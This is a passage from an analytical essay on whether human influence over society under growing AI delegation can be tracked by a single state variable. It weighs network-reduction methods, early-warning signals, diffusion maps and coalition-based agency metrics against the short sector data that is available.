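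In the small economy, the eigenvector gives software 37 percent of the weight instead of 50, so the effective state after software's fall is 0.68 instead of 0.60. The choice of weights also changes the predicted tipping point. If delegation spreads like an infection, with each sector taking back delegated work at rate 1 and each link passing delegation on at rate c, the real network tips when c reaches 1/√3, or 0.58. The eigenvector weights also give 0.58, but Gao and colleagues' equation puts the tipping point at 1/β, or 0.50, where the real network's slowest recovery rate is still 0.13.

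Even these weights do not fully describe a hub and its spokes, because the matrix has a second eigenvalue of the same size and opposite sign. Laurence and colleagues recommend using one variable for each eigenvalue that is about as large as the largest. For a hub and its spokes, that means one variable for the hub and one for the spokes, and the two equations are exact if the spokes are alike. When they generated networks ranging from chains to stars, the single-variable versions became much less accurate as the networks grew more star-like, while the two-variable version remained accurate.

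The same rule calls for two variables whenever a network has two groups with links only between them. AI vendors and their customers come close to this pattern. Jiang and colleagues had already found that two variables seemed to work better in 59 ecosystems with this structure, and Laurence and colleagues' analysis explains why. Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025) similarly caution in *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* that the simple equations behind most warning signals may be inadequate when several eigenvalues are similar in size.

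A single variable can also miss a tipping point when a network contains separate communities. Laurence and colleagues simulated two communities of 100 nodes each, using a model of nerve-cell activity. Nodes were linked to 70 percent of the others within the first community and 40 percent within the second, but to only 0.3 percent of the nodes in the other community. Each community had its own tipping point. Both single-variable versions of the model showed only one, and the researchers needed a second variable to recover the other.

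With eigenvector weights, the effective state can almost leave out half a network. Laurence and colleagues' formula gives the sparser community only about 1 percent of the total weight. If human influence there fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the effective state would fall by 0.006. Weights based on the number of links would give that community 36 percent, and the effective state would fall by 0.22. The eigenvector version predicts its own effective state accurately, but it summarizes the two communities less well than the link-based version.

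Kundu and colleagues tested eigenvector weights in five models and found smaller errors in three and larger errors in two. The weights also placed the tipping point more accurately in the model of species that help one another, but not in a model with two stable states at every node. These results do not support Laurence and colleagues' argument that eigenvector weights should always be preferred.

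### When sectors act in groups

All these versions assume that sectors affect one another in pairs, but sometimes two sectors must act together to affect a third. For example, a hospital might hand its billing to AI only once both its insurer and its software supplier have done so. Two papers from August 2026 extend the reduction to such groups of three.

Tiwari, Hens and Kundu (2026), in *Dimension Reduction of Higher-Order Dynamical Networks*, consider networks in which all influence works through groups. They weight each node by the number of groups it belongs to. For an infection that spreads only this way, their single equation is

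dx/dt = −μx + γβ(1 − x)x²

where μ is the recovery rate, γ the strength of spreading and β the coupling calculated from the groups. If x is instead the share of decisions delegated to AI, a state with high delegation first becomes possible when γβ reaches 4μ, and delegation in that state is already 50 percent.

Group influence makes a system with little delegation easier to tip, but the system still recovers from small disturbances at the rate μ. Peer pressure has the same effect in *The enrichment paradox*. At γβ = 5μ, a shock that raises delegation to 25 percent fades, but after one that raises it to 30 percent, delegation continues rising to 72 percent. If influence acts between pairs instead, recovery slows as the system approaches the threshold.

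*Resilience Beyond Pairwise Networks* (Tiwari, Hens and Kundu, 2026) combines pairwise and group influence. The researchers weight each node by its links plus its groups and keep a separate coupling for each kind of influence, so their equation has one state but two β values. This is useful because the two values can change at different speeds. When the researchers removed nodes step by step, the group coupling often fell faster than the pairwise coupling.

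The extensions have the same weaknesses as the older method. In both papers, the fit was best when the nodes' states were alike, and errors tended to peak near transitions. The version for groups alone fitted a real network of 5,242 scientific collaborators less well than it fitted artificial networks. The researchers attribute this partly to well-connected scientists working mainly with one another. Both papers suggest using several effective states for networks with distinct communities, which would no longer reduce the network to one number.

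### What a version for society would need

*Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that reducing a network to one number requires an accurate map of the network and a description of how its parts change. For human influence, it would also require a measure that means the same thing in every sector.

The map is the easiest part to approximate. Many national statistical agencies publish input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. But purchases are only a rough guide to influence over decisions. A hospital may spend more on electricity than on medical software, yet the power company has no say in whether the hospital lets AI read scans. Courts and regulators affect every sector but sell almost nothing. The tables also leave out most of the cultural and political influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

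Nor does a sale show which way the influence runs. Take an imaginary table with $100 billion of sales between three sectors:

| Sector | Human influence | Sales to the others | Purchases from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.3 | $80 billion | $5 billion |
| Banks | 0.6 | $15 billion | $45 billion |
| Hospitals | 0.9 | $5 billion | $50 billion |

If suppliers influence their customers, each sector's weight should come from its sales, and the effective state is 0.375. If customers influence their suppliers, the weights should come from purchases, and the effective state is 0.735. We can't tell from the table which way the influence runs.

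The published models of delegation and skill describe one population, not linked sectors, and the delegation equation in *The enrichment paradox* is uncalibrated. Most of these models also need two variables, skill and delegation, but the reduction allows only one per node. Sectors probably differ in their rules too, since a hospital faces stricter limits on AI than an advertising agency does. Kundu and colleagues mention a later version of the reduction that lets F and G vary between nodes, but it works only if the differences are modest.

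There seem to be no measures of human influence that can be compared across sectors. National accounts can supply labor share by industry, but that is a poor measure of influence. The EU's database covers only content moderation, and the few studies of fallback capacity measure different things in different professions. The weighted average would count a score of 0.6 for pilots who fly without a navigation computer as equal to 0.6 for endoscopists who work without AI, although the two scores are not equivalent.

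Analysts could begin with only the sign of each link, meaning whether more of one quantity raises or lowers another, using methods that Proverbio and colleagues describe. They argue that researchers should first check whether a system can tip, because warning signals are misleading when computed for a system that cannot. In their diagram of a shallow lake, every feedback loop is reinforcing, which makes the lake a strong candidate for having two stable states. In a brain circuit linked to Parkinson's disease, only one of four loops is reinforcing, so the signs alone do not show whether it can tip. Human influence is probably more like the brain circuit, because it has both the reinforcing loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe and the resistance that Jedlička emphasizes.

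### A good average can be a poor warning

Even with all of these data, an effective state that follows the average level well might give little warning. A warning signal depends on the recovery rate, but the tests described above compared only resting levels and where they change.

The single equation can also give the correct level because its errors offset each other. In one of the models in *Resilience Beyond Pairwise Networks*, the equation tended to overstate the influence of pairs and understate that of groups, and the two errors partly canceled. These errors may not cancel when the same equation is used to estimate the recovery rate.

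The weights are a further problem. They reflect how much a sector influences others, but the slow direction depends on where recovery is failing. To see the effect, let each sector of the small economy recover from its own disturbances at the rate 1, and let each link pass on displacements at the rate 0.1. All four sectors receive independent shocks of equal strength. Then one sector gradually loses its own ability to recover, until the slowest recovery rate in the network has fallen from 0.83 to 0.05. The variances grow as follows:

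| Observable | Hospitals lose their recovery | Software loses its recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The troubled sector alone | 20-fold | 19-fold |
| Effective state (weighted by links) | 3.3-fold | 15-fold |
| Plain mean | 6.0-fold | 7.5-fold |

The effective state does well if the hub is in trouble, but worse than the plain mean if a spoke is. For example, emergency dispatch may have little influence on how other sectors use AI, so the effective state would give it a small weight however badly it was failing.

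This example gives the sectors different recovery rates, which breaks the assumption that all of them follow the same rules. But identical rules would not prevent the problem. If F is curved, sectors in different states recover at different rates, and in a network with hubs the states usually differ.

Changes in the network can also move the effective state, even if every sector stays the same. With software at 0.3 and the spokes at 0.9, adding a two-way link between hospitals and banks, as strong as the others, raises the effective state from 0.60 to 0.675. If analysts updated the weights every year, shifts in trade could look like a recovery of human influence. Fixed weights would prevent that but become less accurate as the network changed.

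The best weights for a warning signal follow the slow direction. An analyst can calculate that direction from the equations if they are known, and otherwise has to estimate the weights from the fluctuations.

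## Can the leading sector, or the right observable, be found from data?

Several methods can find the slow direction in simulated data, and one has identified people who were about to get the flu. But most of them need thousands of observations or many repetitions of the same process, and we have neither for society. With 10 to 20 sector series of a few hundred points each, an analyst could probably detect a slowdown that affected many sectors at once. A single leading sector would stand out only if it had slowed a great deal.

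### Sectors that swing together

In 2012, Luonan Chen and colleagues suggested looking for a group of variables that start to fluctuate widely and together. They wanted to find genes and proteins whose behavior changes just before a disease begins, so they called such a group a dynamical network biomarker. In an economy, the group would be the leading sectors.

To see why such a group should appear, let z be the system's position along the slow direction. Each sector's delegation share, measured from its normal level, is then

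xᵢ = vᵢ·z + eᵢ

where vᵢ is the sector's loading and eᵢ covers all its other fluctuations. As recovery slows, the variance of z grows while the other fluctuations stay the same. Liu, Aihara and Chen (2013), in *Dynamical network biomarkers for identifying critical transitions and their driving networks*, derive three signs from this:

1. The variance of a sector in the group is vᵢ²·Var(z) + Var(eᵢ), so it rises with Var(z).
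2. The correlation between two sectors in the group approaches 1, or −1 if their loadings have opposite signs, because z increasingly dominates both.
3. The correlation between a sector in the group and one outside it, whose loading is 0, approaches 0. The two have only their other fluctuations in common, and these make up less and less of the first sector's movements.

A single index combines the three signs, with all correlations counted as positive:

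index = standard deviation in the group × correlation within the group / correlation with outsiders

Suppose each sector in the group has a loading of 1. In every sector of the economy, the other fluctuations have a variance of 1, and their covariance between any two sectors is 0.3. If z recovers like the simple system in the first section, with σ² = 1, the signs develop as follows:

| Recovery rate | Var(z) | Standard deviation in the group | Correlation within the group | Correlation with outsiders | Index |
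|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 17.7 |

The index rises 6.6-fold, while the variance of a sector in the group rises only fourfold. But the index's larger rise depends on the outsiders having a loading of exactly 0. If they had a loading of 0.3, as weakly linked sectors might, their correlation with the group would rise from 0.36 to 0.61 instead of falling, and the index would only double.

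### Seventeen volunteers and a flu virus

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying critical states of complex diseases using single-sample dynamic network biomarkers*, tested a version of the index on data from 17 healthy adults whom researchers had infected with influenza. The data covered about 11,600 genes at 16 times, from 24 hours before infection to 108 hours after. Nine of the volunteers fell ill.

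The original index requires several samples from the same stage, but Liu and colleagues had only one per person at each time, so they used 16 samples from before the infection as a reference. For each later sample, they measured how far every gene was from its reference average and how much adding the sample to the reference changed the correlation between pairs of genes. They then sorted the genes with large changes into groups and kept the group with the highest index.

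An index above 2 counted as an alarm. The alarm went off for all nine people who fell ill, at least 8 hours before their symptoms, and for one of the eight who stayed healthy.

That is impressive, but the researchers chose the threshold of 2 empirically and did not test it on a second set of volunteers. It is also unclear whether they detected slowing down. The distance from a reference average is large whenever a gene moves to a new level, even if the gene then hardly fluctuates. Of the 25 genes that appeared in all nine leading groups, 19 have known links to the response to viruses. The alarm may therefore have detected an immune response that had already begun, which would help a doctor but would be weak evidence about tipping points.

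The results also depend on details of the method. The 2017 paper puts the tipping point of a common lung cancer at stage IIIB, based on the average index of 10 patients at that stage. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection for disease tipping points by landscape dynamic network biomarkers*, calculated the index around each gene and averaged the 20 highest values. This version produced no false alarm in the flu data, but it put the tipping point of the same cancer at stage IIB. However, the two studies had slightly different aims. The first aimed to find the last stage before the cancer spreads to distant organs, and the second the stage after which survival worsens.

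### One history and a million groups

In the flu study, 17 people went through the same process, and the researchers knew who had fallen ill. Society has only one history, so an analyst would have to calculate standard deviations and correlations from successive months, and a five-year window would mix months with very different AI systems. Countries could perhaps stand in for volunteers, but their histories are not independent because AI companies release new models in many countries at once.

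These releases also produce false signs of a leading group. If a new model makes all 20 sectors delegate more for a few months, variance and correlation rise in all of them. The index partly corrects for this, because the correlations inside and outside any group rise together and cancel. But if only five of the sectors use AI heavily, those five will vary widely and together while the others hardly change. The releases then take the place of z, and larger releases raise its variance just as slower recovery would.

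The index cannot separate these two explanations because its value does not depend on the order of the months. Autocorrelation would help because, in the simple model, larger shocks do not raise it unless they also last longer.

Some groups will also look like the leading group by chance, because twenty sectors can form more than a million groups (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). This can happen even among the 190 possible pairs. With 60 monthly observations, two unrelated sectors typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, but even if all the sectors were unrelated, the strongest correlation among the 190 pairs would be around 0.38. That pair's index would be nearly four times as high as a typical pair's. Analysts can avoid this by naming the candidate group in advance, or by choosing it from the first part of the record and testing it on the rest.

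Even a group that passes such a test may not indicate a tipping point. Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues have been studying how correlations change under stress since 1987. In *It is Useful to Analyze Correlation Graphs* (2022), they discuss three possible causes of such changes: an approaching tipping point, the dynamics of a limited capacity to adapt, and an approach to the limit of survival. They call the tipping-point explanation a "useful metaphor" because nobody has observed the hidden system that is supposed to tip.

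One of their examples is China's effort to build world-class universities. At first, money largely determined how fast the universities rose in the rankings. Later, each university's culture and management mattered more. Under those conditions, universities would move together at first and drift apart afterwards without any tipping point. Delegation could follow the same pattern across sectors if the price of AI held every sector back at first and local rules mattered more later.

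Gorban and colleagues also mention work on stock markets and a study in which correlations between public fears in different regions could predict political crises. They do not report how well either kind of prediction worked, so these examples only weakly support using the method on sectors.

### When influence seems to vanish

In *Utilizing Causal Network Markers to Identify Tipping Points ahead of Critical Transition*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the direction of influence between variables instead of their correlation. They measure it with Granger causality, which is how much one variable's past improves predictions of a second variable beyond what that variable's own past allows.

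They prove that Granger causality from the leading group to variables with a loading of 0 vanishes near a tipping point. The group's variables still contain the predictive information, but the growing swings of z mask it. The proposed marker is 1 divided by the average strength of this causality, so it should rise sharply before the transition.

It did so in simulations of a five-gene network and of pollinator species that benefit one another through shared plants. Bian and colleagues also report that their markers predicted epileptic seizures from brain recordings more accurately than the original index did.

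In a short record, however, the estimated influence never falls to zero. With 60 months of data, chance alone produces an average strength of about 1/60. The marker would level off at around 60, and a real influence of about 1/60 would be hard to distinguish from no influence. The proof also requires outsiders to have a loading of exactly 0, which may not be true of linked sectors.

### The pattern that fades slowest

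A list of leading sectors treats each sector as either in or out, but a better observable might give them unequal weights. Lohmann and Gottwald (2025), in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points*, propose a way to find it. After a disturbance, the expected value of any observable returns to normal as a sum of patterns that fade at different rates:

expected deviation = c₁·φ₁·exp(−r₁t) + c₂·φ₂·exp(−r₂t) + …

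Each φ depends on where the system starts, each r is how fast that pattern fades, and each c is how much of it the observable contains. In the two-room house, φ₁ is the sum of the two temperature deviations and φ₂ is their difference. One room's temperature contains both, so the difference dilutes the signal. An observable made only of φ₁, the slowest pattern to fade, avoids this. If the valley is lopsided, φ₁ can also be curved so that it responds more strongly to swings toward the hilltop.

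(A system that can jump between two valleys has an even slower pattern, which describes those jumps. It does not appear in data from before the first jump.)

Lohmann and Gottwald estimate φ₁ without knowing the equations, using a technique called a diffusion map:

1. Scale all variables to the same variance and treat each observation as a point. With 20 sectors, each month is a point in a 20-dimensional space.
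2. Give each pair of points a similarity of exp(−distance²/ε²), where ε determines how close two points must be to count as similar.
3. Imagine a walker who hops at random between points and prefers similar ones, with a correction for crowded regions.
4. Assign a value to each point so that the differences between the values fade as slowly as possible while the walker moves around. These values usually change along the longest dimension of the cloud of points, because the walker takes longest to cross it.
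5. Calculate the same observable for earlier data and check whether its variance and autocorrelation have risen since.

The first test used a simulated system with two variables, x and y, and two stable states. It extrapolated the falling recovery rates of several observables to predict when the system would tip. The recovery rate of x − y could not predict the tipping at all, and early data for y gave a date that was far too late. The sum x + y worked well close to the tipping point. The observable from the diffusion map was the most accurate, even with data from further away.

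They then applied the method to 83 variables from Lohmann and colleagues' global ocean model, in which the Atlantic circulation collapses. Each of the four runs covered 33,000 years, with more fresh water entering the North Atlantic in each successive run. Between the first run and the last, the variance of an observable based on φ₁ rose 21-fold. The salinity of the deep North Atlantic, the single variable most closely related to φ₁, did fairly well on its own, with a 12-fold rise in variance.

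But this pattern became the slowest only in the last run, about 93 percent of the way from the first run to the tipping point. At 80 percent, it was not among the two slowest. In the earlier runs, the slowest pattern was cold water from the Southern Ocean spreading through the deep sea and taking centuries to disappear. That pattern had nothing to do with the collapse, so an analyst who used the method early would have watched the wrong pattern. Fallback capacity could cause the same mistake, because skill always recovers slowly in the models of delegation.

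### Ten thousand points

The data sets in Lohmann and Gottwald's paper typically contain about 10,000 points. Society has nothing comparable:

| Record | Points by December 2026 | Time needed for 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly US labor share | 319 | 2,500 years |
| A monthly series that began in 2010 | about 200 | 833 years |
| Daily figures from the EU's database of moderation decisions | about 1,160 | 27 years |

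Conditions also have to stay nearly constant while the points accumulate, which is easy to arrange in a model ocean but unlikely over 27 years of AI development.

A smaller sample may suffice if the sectors move in only one or two directions. If all 20 fluctuate independently, 200 months are far too few. Each month's nearest neighbor would typically be about 60 percent as far away as the average month, so the walker would have no close neighbors to step to.

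A diffusion map does not use the order of the observations, so an analyst could try to replace 10,000 months with 10,000 firms observed once each. But firms differ permanently in size, trade and management, and these differences would also stretch the cloud of points. The analyst might mistake them for a slow pattern of recovery.

Diffusion maps ignore the order of the data points in time, which causes another problem. Strong shocks can spread the points widely in a direction in which recovery is fast, and the map can then pick out that direction instead of the slow one. The combined index has the same problem. Anyone who uses a diffusion map should therefore also check that the autocorrelation of the resulting observable has risen.

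### Weighted averages from short records

Two simpler methods use only weighted sums of the variables. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum with the highest variance, and the method of min/max autocorrelation factors finds the one with the highest autocorrelation. The second method rescales the data so that every weighted sum has the same variance, then finds the one that changes least from one observation to the next.

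The two-room house shows how the two methods differ. With the weak thermostat, the sum of the temperatures had a variance of 10σ² and their difference only 0.24σ². Suppose somebody keeps moving a fan heater between the rooms, which multiplies the variance of the shocks to the difference by 100. The difference now has a variance of 24σ², so principal component analysis would select it. But its autocorrelation from one hour to the next is only 0.02, compared with 0.90 for the sum, so the autocorrelation method would correctly select the sum.

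With short records, neither method does well. Laitinen and Lahti (2022), in *Probabilistic Multivariate Early Warning Signals*, compared methods on data that resemble a small set of sector series. They simulated communities of 4 to 20 species of plants and pollinators over 50 to 250 points in time, while conditions worsened for some or all of the pollinators. They set each method to raise a false alarm about 10 percent of the time:

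| Method | Approaching collapses detected |
|---|---|
| One autocorrelation, estimated jointly from all species | 71% |
| Average of the species' separate autocorrelations | 51% |
| Variance of the combination with the highest autocorrelation | 40% |
| Autocorrelation of that combination | 34% |
| Highest autocorrelation of any one species | 31% |

The method based on principal components did not rank in the top five. With only 50 data points, the joint estimate detected about half of the approaching collapses, while the others did little better than chance. Laitinen and Lahti left out a measure that other researchers had proposed as a warning signal for the collapse of Lehman Brothers, because it needs more data.

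The joint estimate works well because it combines small changes across many series. Suppose monthly autocorrelation rises from 0.50 to 0.55 in all 20 sectors from one decade to the next. In any one sector, this rise is less than half its standard error. If the sectors' shocks are independent, the average rise across all 20 is about twice its standard error. This calculation measures each sector's fluctuations separately before averaging, whereas an average delegation share mixes them together first.

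However, the joint estimate doesn't show which sector is in trouble. It also did no better than the other methods when conditions worsened for only one or two of ten species. Laitinen and Lahti tested it on only one ecological model, so its advantage over the other methods might be smaller elsewhere.

### Choosing a few sectors to watch

An analyst who knows how sectors influence one another could instead watch only a few of them. In *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2023) simulated networks of roughly 100 nodes, each of which could settle in a low or a high state. The links pulled nodes toward the high state, and as the researchers strengthened the links, the nodes jumped in several batches rather than all at once.

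The best nodes to watch had not yet jumped and had either many neighbors or neighbors that had already jumped. Five such nodes gave a signal at least as good as the whole network's. The rank correlation between their average standard deviation and the strength of the links was 0.87, compared with about 0.8 for all nodes. Five random nodes gave no useful signal, and neither did nodes that had already jumped.

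As a result, the analyst has to choose again after every batch. If software companies hand most of their decisions to AI, their figures may be of little use for predicting what comes next, and the analyst would need to watch the sectors most closely linked to them. Something similar may happen in disease. *Detecting early-warning signals of type 1 diabetes and its leading biomolecular networks* describes two leading groups of genes in mice, each of which marks a different critical time.

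The direction of the change also matters. When all nodes started in the high state and the links weakened, the nodes with the least input from their neighbors fell first and gave the best warning. For human influence, an analyst who does not know what the links do could pick the wrong sectors. In the small economy from the previous section, software has three links, and hospitals, banks and schools have one each. If the links spread delegation, software is the most exposed and the best sector to watch. If they instead help sectors keep human control, for example by sharing trained staff, software has the most support and the other three are better to watch.

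Without a map of the network, MacLaren and colleagues could still choose the five nodes with the largest standard deviations, which worked about as well. But the results were much worse when they chose these nodes from only 10 observations. They normally had 250 observations at each link strength and counted a stage only if it covered at least 15 strengths. Each stage therefore had at least 3,750 observations, all from a system that had time to settle after each change in conditions.

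### What 20 sector series could show

Of these methods, the joint estimate of autocorrelation is the most suitable for 10 to 20 series of a few hundred points. It could show that disturbances now last longer across the sectors as a group. Shared shocks weaken it, though, because it treats the shocks in each sector as independent. If the shocks in any two of 20 sectors have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 series contain about as much information on autocorrelation as 3.5 independent ones. With ten years of monthly data before and after the change, a rise in the joint estimate from 0.50 to 0.55 would then be smaller than its standard error. A rise to about 0.62 would be twice the standard error.

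Subtracting the average of all sectors from each series would remove many shared shocks, but it would also remove the signal if the sectors were slowing down together. Estimating the effects of major AI model releases separately, using their known dates, is safer.

The analyst could then test each sector separately for signs that it leads. With 20 tests, a rise should be at least about 2.8 times its standard error before it counts as evidence, or chance will produce too many false leaders. A rise in one sector's autocorrelation from 0.50 to 0.95 between two decades would easily pass, but a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would not, even though it means the recovery rate has fallen by about half.

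The EU's database already allows a small trial. An analyst could calculate the weekly automated share of decisions for each of 15 types of content on one platform, which would give about 165 weeks of data by December 2026. If the weekly autocorrelation is 0.5 in the first half and the shocks again have a correlation of 0.5, a joint rise to about 0.65 would be twice its standard error. That rise would mean the recovery rate had fallen from 0.69 to 0.43 per week. This would show that the platform's routines take longer to return to normal, and the analyst could look up what the platform changed over that period.

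## Does human influence over society have a single state variable?

Human influence over society probably does not have a single state variable today, but it could acquire one if its parts became more tightly linked. The methods in the previous section cannot settle this, because they find a slowest or strongest pattern in any data. One number can describe the whole system only if one recovery rate is much slower than all the others. Displacements in every other direction then die away quickly, leaving only movement along the slow direction. The system's position along that direction is its order parameter, a variable that summarizes the collective state and that the other variables follow.

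### Two domains and the link between them

Let x and y be how far human influence in the economy and in the state has moved from its normal level. Each recovers at the rate 1, and a loss in one causes losses in the other with strength c:

dx/dt = −x + c·y

dy/dt = −y + c·x

As in the two-room house, the sum and the difference each recover at their own rate, here 1 − c for the sum and 1 + c for the difference. The last two columns of the table show what remains two units of time after people lose 10 points of influence in the economy alone:

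| c | Recovery rate of the sum | Recovery rate of the difference | Ratio | Loss left in the economy | Loss in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 19 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

When c is 0.9, the two domains soon have almost the same loss. A total loss of 8.2 points then means that each domain has lost about 4, so the sum serves as an order parameter. When c is 0.1, the sum still follows its own equation, but an analyst can't tell from it how the loss is divided and would have to track both domains.

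At c = 1 the sum stops recovering, which is the tipping point. An order parameter therefore emerges as the system approaches that point, even if it had none before. But it may not describe society as a whole. Suppose the economy still recovers at the rate 1, the state recovers at only 0.05, and c is 0.1. The pair then recovers at rates of 0.04 and 1.01, so there is clearly one slow variable. Along the slow direction, however, the economy moves only a tenth as far as the state. The slow variable would be human influence over government, and most of the economy's fluctuations would be unrelated to it.

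### Links that run both ways

The main reason to expect a single variable is Kulveit and colleagues' claim that losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Three domains can produce such a variable with weaker links than two can. If all three affect one another with strength c, the slowest rate is 1 − 2c and the other two are 1 + c. Links of 0.45 therefore bring the slowest rate down to 0.1, whereas two domains would require links of 0.9.

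Recovery slows only if losses spread in both directions, though. If the economy affects the state with strength 0.9 but the state affects the economy with strength only 0.1, the recovery rates are 0.7 and 1.3, because they depend on the product of the two strengths. If only one affects the other, both rates stay at 1, however strong the effect is. Kulveit and colleagues describe links in several directions but do not estimate their strengths.

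One domain can still tip another even if they share no slow variable. *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (2025) examines pairs in which an upstream system affects a downstream one. Even a simple linear link can produce many different sequences of tipping, depending on its strength and on how quickly each system changes. If links are weak, rising outside pressure may not start a cascade, and Hastings and colleagues note that the parts can tip separately. This could easily happen to human influence, since courts, companies and newspapers have different rules, staff and ways of correcting mistakes.

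The resistance that Jedlička expects may also give some links the opposite sign. For example, if people who lose influence in the economy respond by voting for tighter public control of AI, the sign of one link reverses. Both recovery rates are then 1 however strong the links are, so there is no slow direction, and the two domains swing back and forth as they return to normal.

Jedlička also points out that people respond to what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If people react to the AI they expect next year, their expectations are a state variable too. Two countries with the same human influence today could move in opposite directions because only one is alarmed. But Jedlička supports the argument with historical parallels, not measurements, so it remains open whether resistance would be strong enough to cancel the reinforcing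 links.

### When influence moves between people

A single number can also stay constant while influence passes from one group to another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents effective human agency as a number from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that this does not specify how influence is distributed among people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it. For example, a delivery company's managers might use AI to get exactly the routes they want while the drivers lose any say over their working day.

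The problem remains if an analyst measures each person's power and then combines the results. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses this method to define a goal for AI systems, and warns that a system pursuing the combined figure might redistribute power between people.

*Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state–society interaction* (Kavadar, Demirci and Isik, 2026) presents a small model in which the power of the state and the power of society each grow toward a limit while holding the other back. If both adjust equally fast and hold each other back with equal strength a, the equations imply that total power recovers at the rate 1 and the balance between them at (1 − a)/(1 + a). At a = 0.9, the balance recovers 19 times more slowly than the total, so a warning signal based only on total power could miss the slowdown.

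That is the same ratio as in the two-domain example at c = 0.9, but here the sum is the fast variable and the difference is the slow one, so somebody who tracked total power would see no slowing. The model is a mathematical illustration that Kavadar and colleagues did not fit to any country. Their own simulation "close to the coexistence threshold" is less extreme, with a slow rate about a third of the fast one. Still, the model shows that a single state variable, if one exists, need not be the total amount of human influence.

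*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2025) proposes an index of how power is shifting between the groups that shape AI. The index would combine several dimensions of power, including its bases, means, scope and degree, and experts would help decide its exact content. It could be useful for following broad changes, but a weighted average can be calculated even if its components don't move together.

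### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux instead ask which groups can settle a decision. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups choose between options. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everybody else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. When five partners run an accounting firm by majority vote, any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten of these coalitions.

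They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members a minimal coalition has, and who those members are. They also describe three ways in which AI could erode human agency. In disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems become members of the groups that decide. In agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach people. The firm's minimal coalitions would change as follows:

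| Who votes | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions with only people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five partners | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three partners, after software replaces two | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Five partners and two AI systems | 35 | 4 | 5 |
| Five partners, but AI selects the options | 10 | 3 | 10 |

The metrics do not all change together. Minimal coalitions shrink when software replaces two partners but grow when two AI systems join the vote, and their composition changes only in the second case. Agenda control changes none of the voting figures. If AI forwards two of the firm's 20 job applicants, the partners still decide by majority, but they can choose only between those two, which are one of 190 possible pairs. To detect this, an auditor would have to count coalitions over all 20 applicants, including the 18 the partners never saw.

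The model has a single end state, in which only one minimal coalition remains and it decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a society is from that state. But a dictatorship without any AI also fits the literal description, as does a jury whose twelve members must all agree. An auditor would therefore need at least two measures, one of how concentrated power is and one of who holds it.

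Even all three metrics together would not be a complete set of state variables. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux says people might be unable to leave the end state because the AI systems might not return power, people might no longer have the skills to take it back, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. Two firms with identical coalitions could therefore have very different prospects if only one still had skilled accountants.

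Coalitions defined by formal voting rules would also make a poor warning signal. Three votes remain a majority of five until someone changes the membership or the rules, so there are few small fluctuations to analyze. The metrics seem better suited to the "agency audits" the researchers are developing, which would assess how a new AI model affects human decision-making.

### One dimension in 10,000 years of history

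The best evidence that one number can summarize a society comes from historians and archaeologists. *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 variables on societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years into nine characteristics, such as population, territory, levels of hierarchy, government, writing and money. Correlations between pairs of these characteristics ranged from 0.49 to 0.88. The first principal component, the weighted sum with the highest variance, accounted for 77 percent of the variation across 414 records.

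They also tested whether the pattern held in regions they had not used to find it, by leaving out one world region at a time and predicting each characteristic of its societies from the other eight characteristics. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the median score was 0.91 for North America and 0.70 for East Asia, but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia. The characteristics clearly tend to occur together, though less predictably in some regions.

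Critics questioned whether there was only one dimension. *Reply to Tosh et al*, by Currie, Turchin and colleagues, responds to a proposal to add population density and an objection to how the team filled gaps in the data. It argues that density is hard to interpret, since a small, simple society near a rich source of food can be very dense, and that the team's result held under different ways of handling missing data.

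A later reanalysis, *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020), is stronger evidence against a single state variable. It accepted the first component but also examined the second, which accounts for only 6 percent of the variation. As societies became more complex, their scores on the second component tended to fall, then rise, then fall again. Societies first grew mainly in size. Past a certain size, they mainly developed writing, money and other ways of handling information, and then they grew mainly in size again. Shin and colleagues suggest that some societies may have collapsed because their handling of information did not keep up with their size. If so, the gap between the two would help determine what happens to a society next, and the first component alone would not show it.

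Turchin and colleagues note that the nine characteristics probably change at different speeds. Societies in Italy kept writing and coins after the fall of Rome, and a society that keeps them may grow again more easily. A shrunken empire with writing and a growing chiefdom without it could have similar overall scores but different futures.

An analyst could easily mistake clusters in the same data for stable states with a tipping point between them. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, sorted 271 past societies into five clusters within two broad types. Shin and colleagues also found two clusters, but concluded that the lower one was probably an artifact of when researchers' records of each region began. The database also has at most one record per society per century, so it cannot show how quickly societies recover from disturbances that last months or years.

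### A strong common factor without a common state

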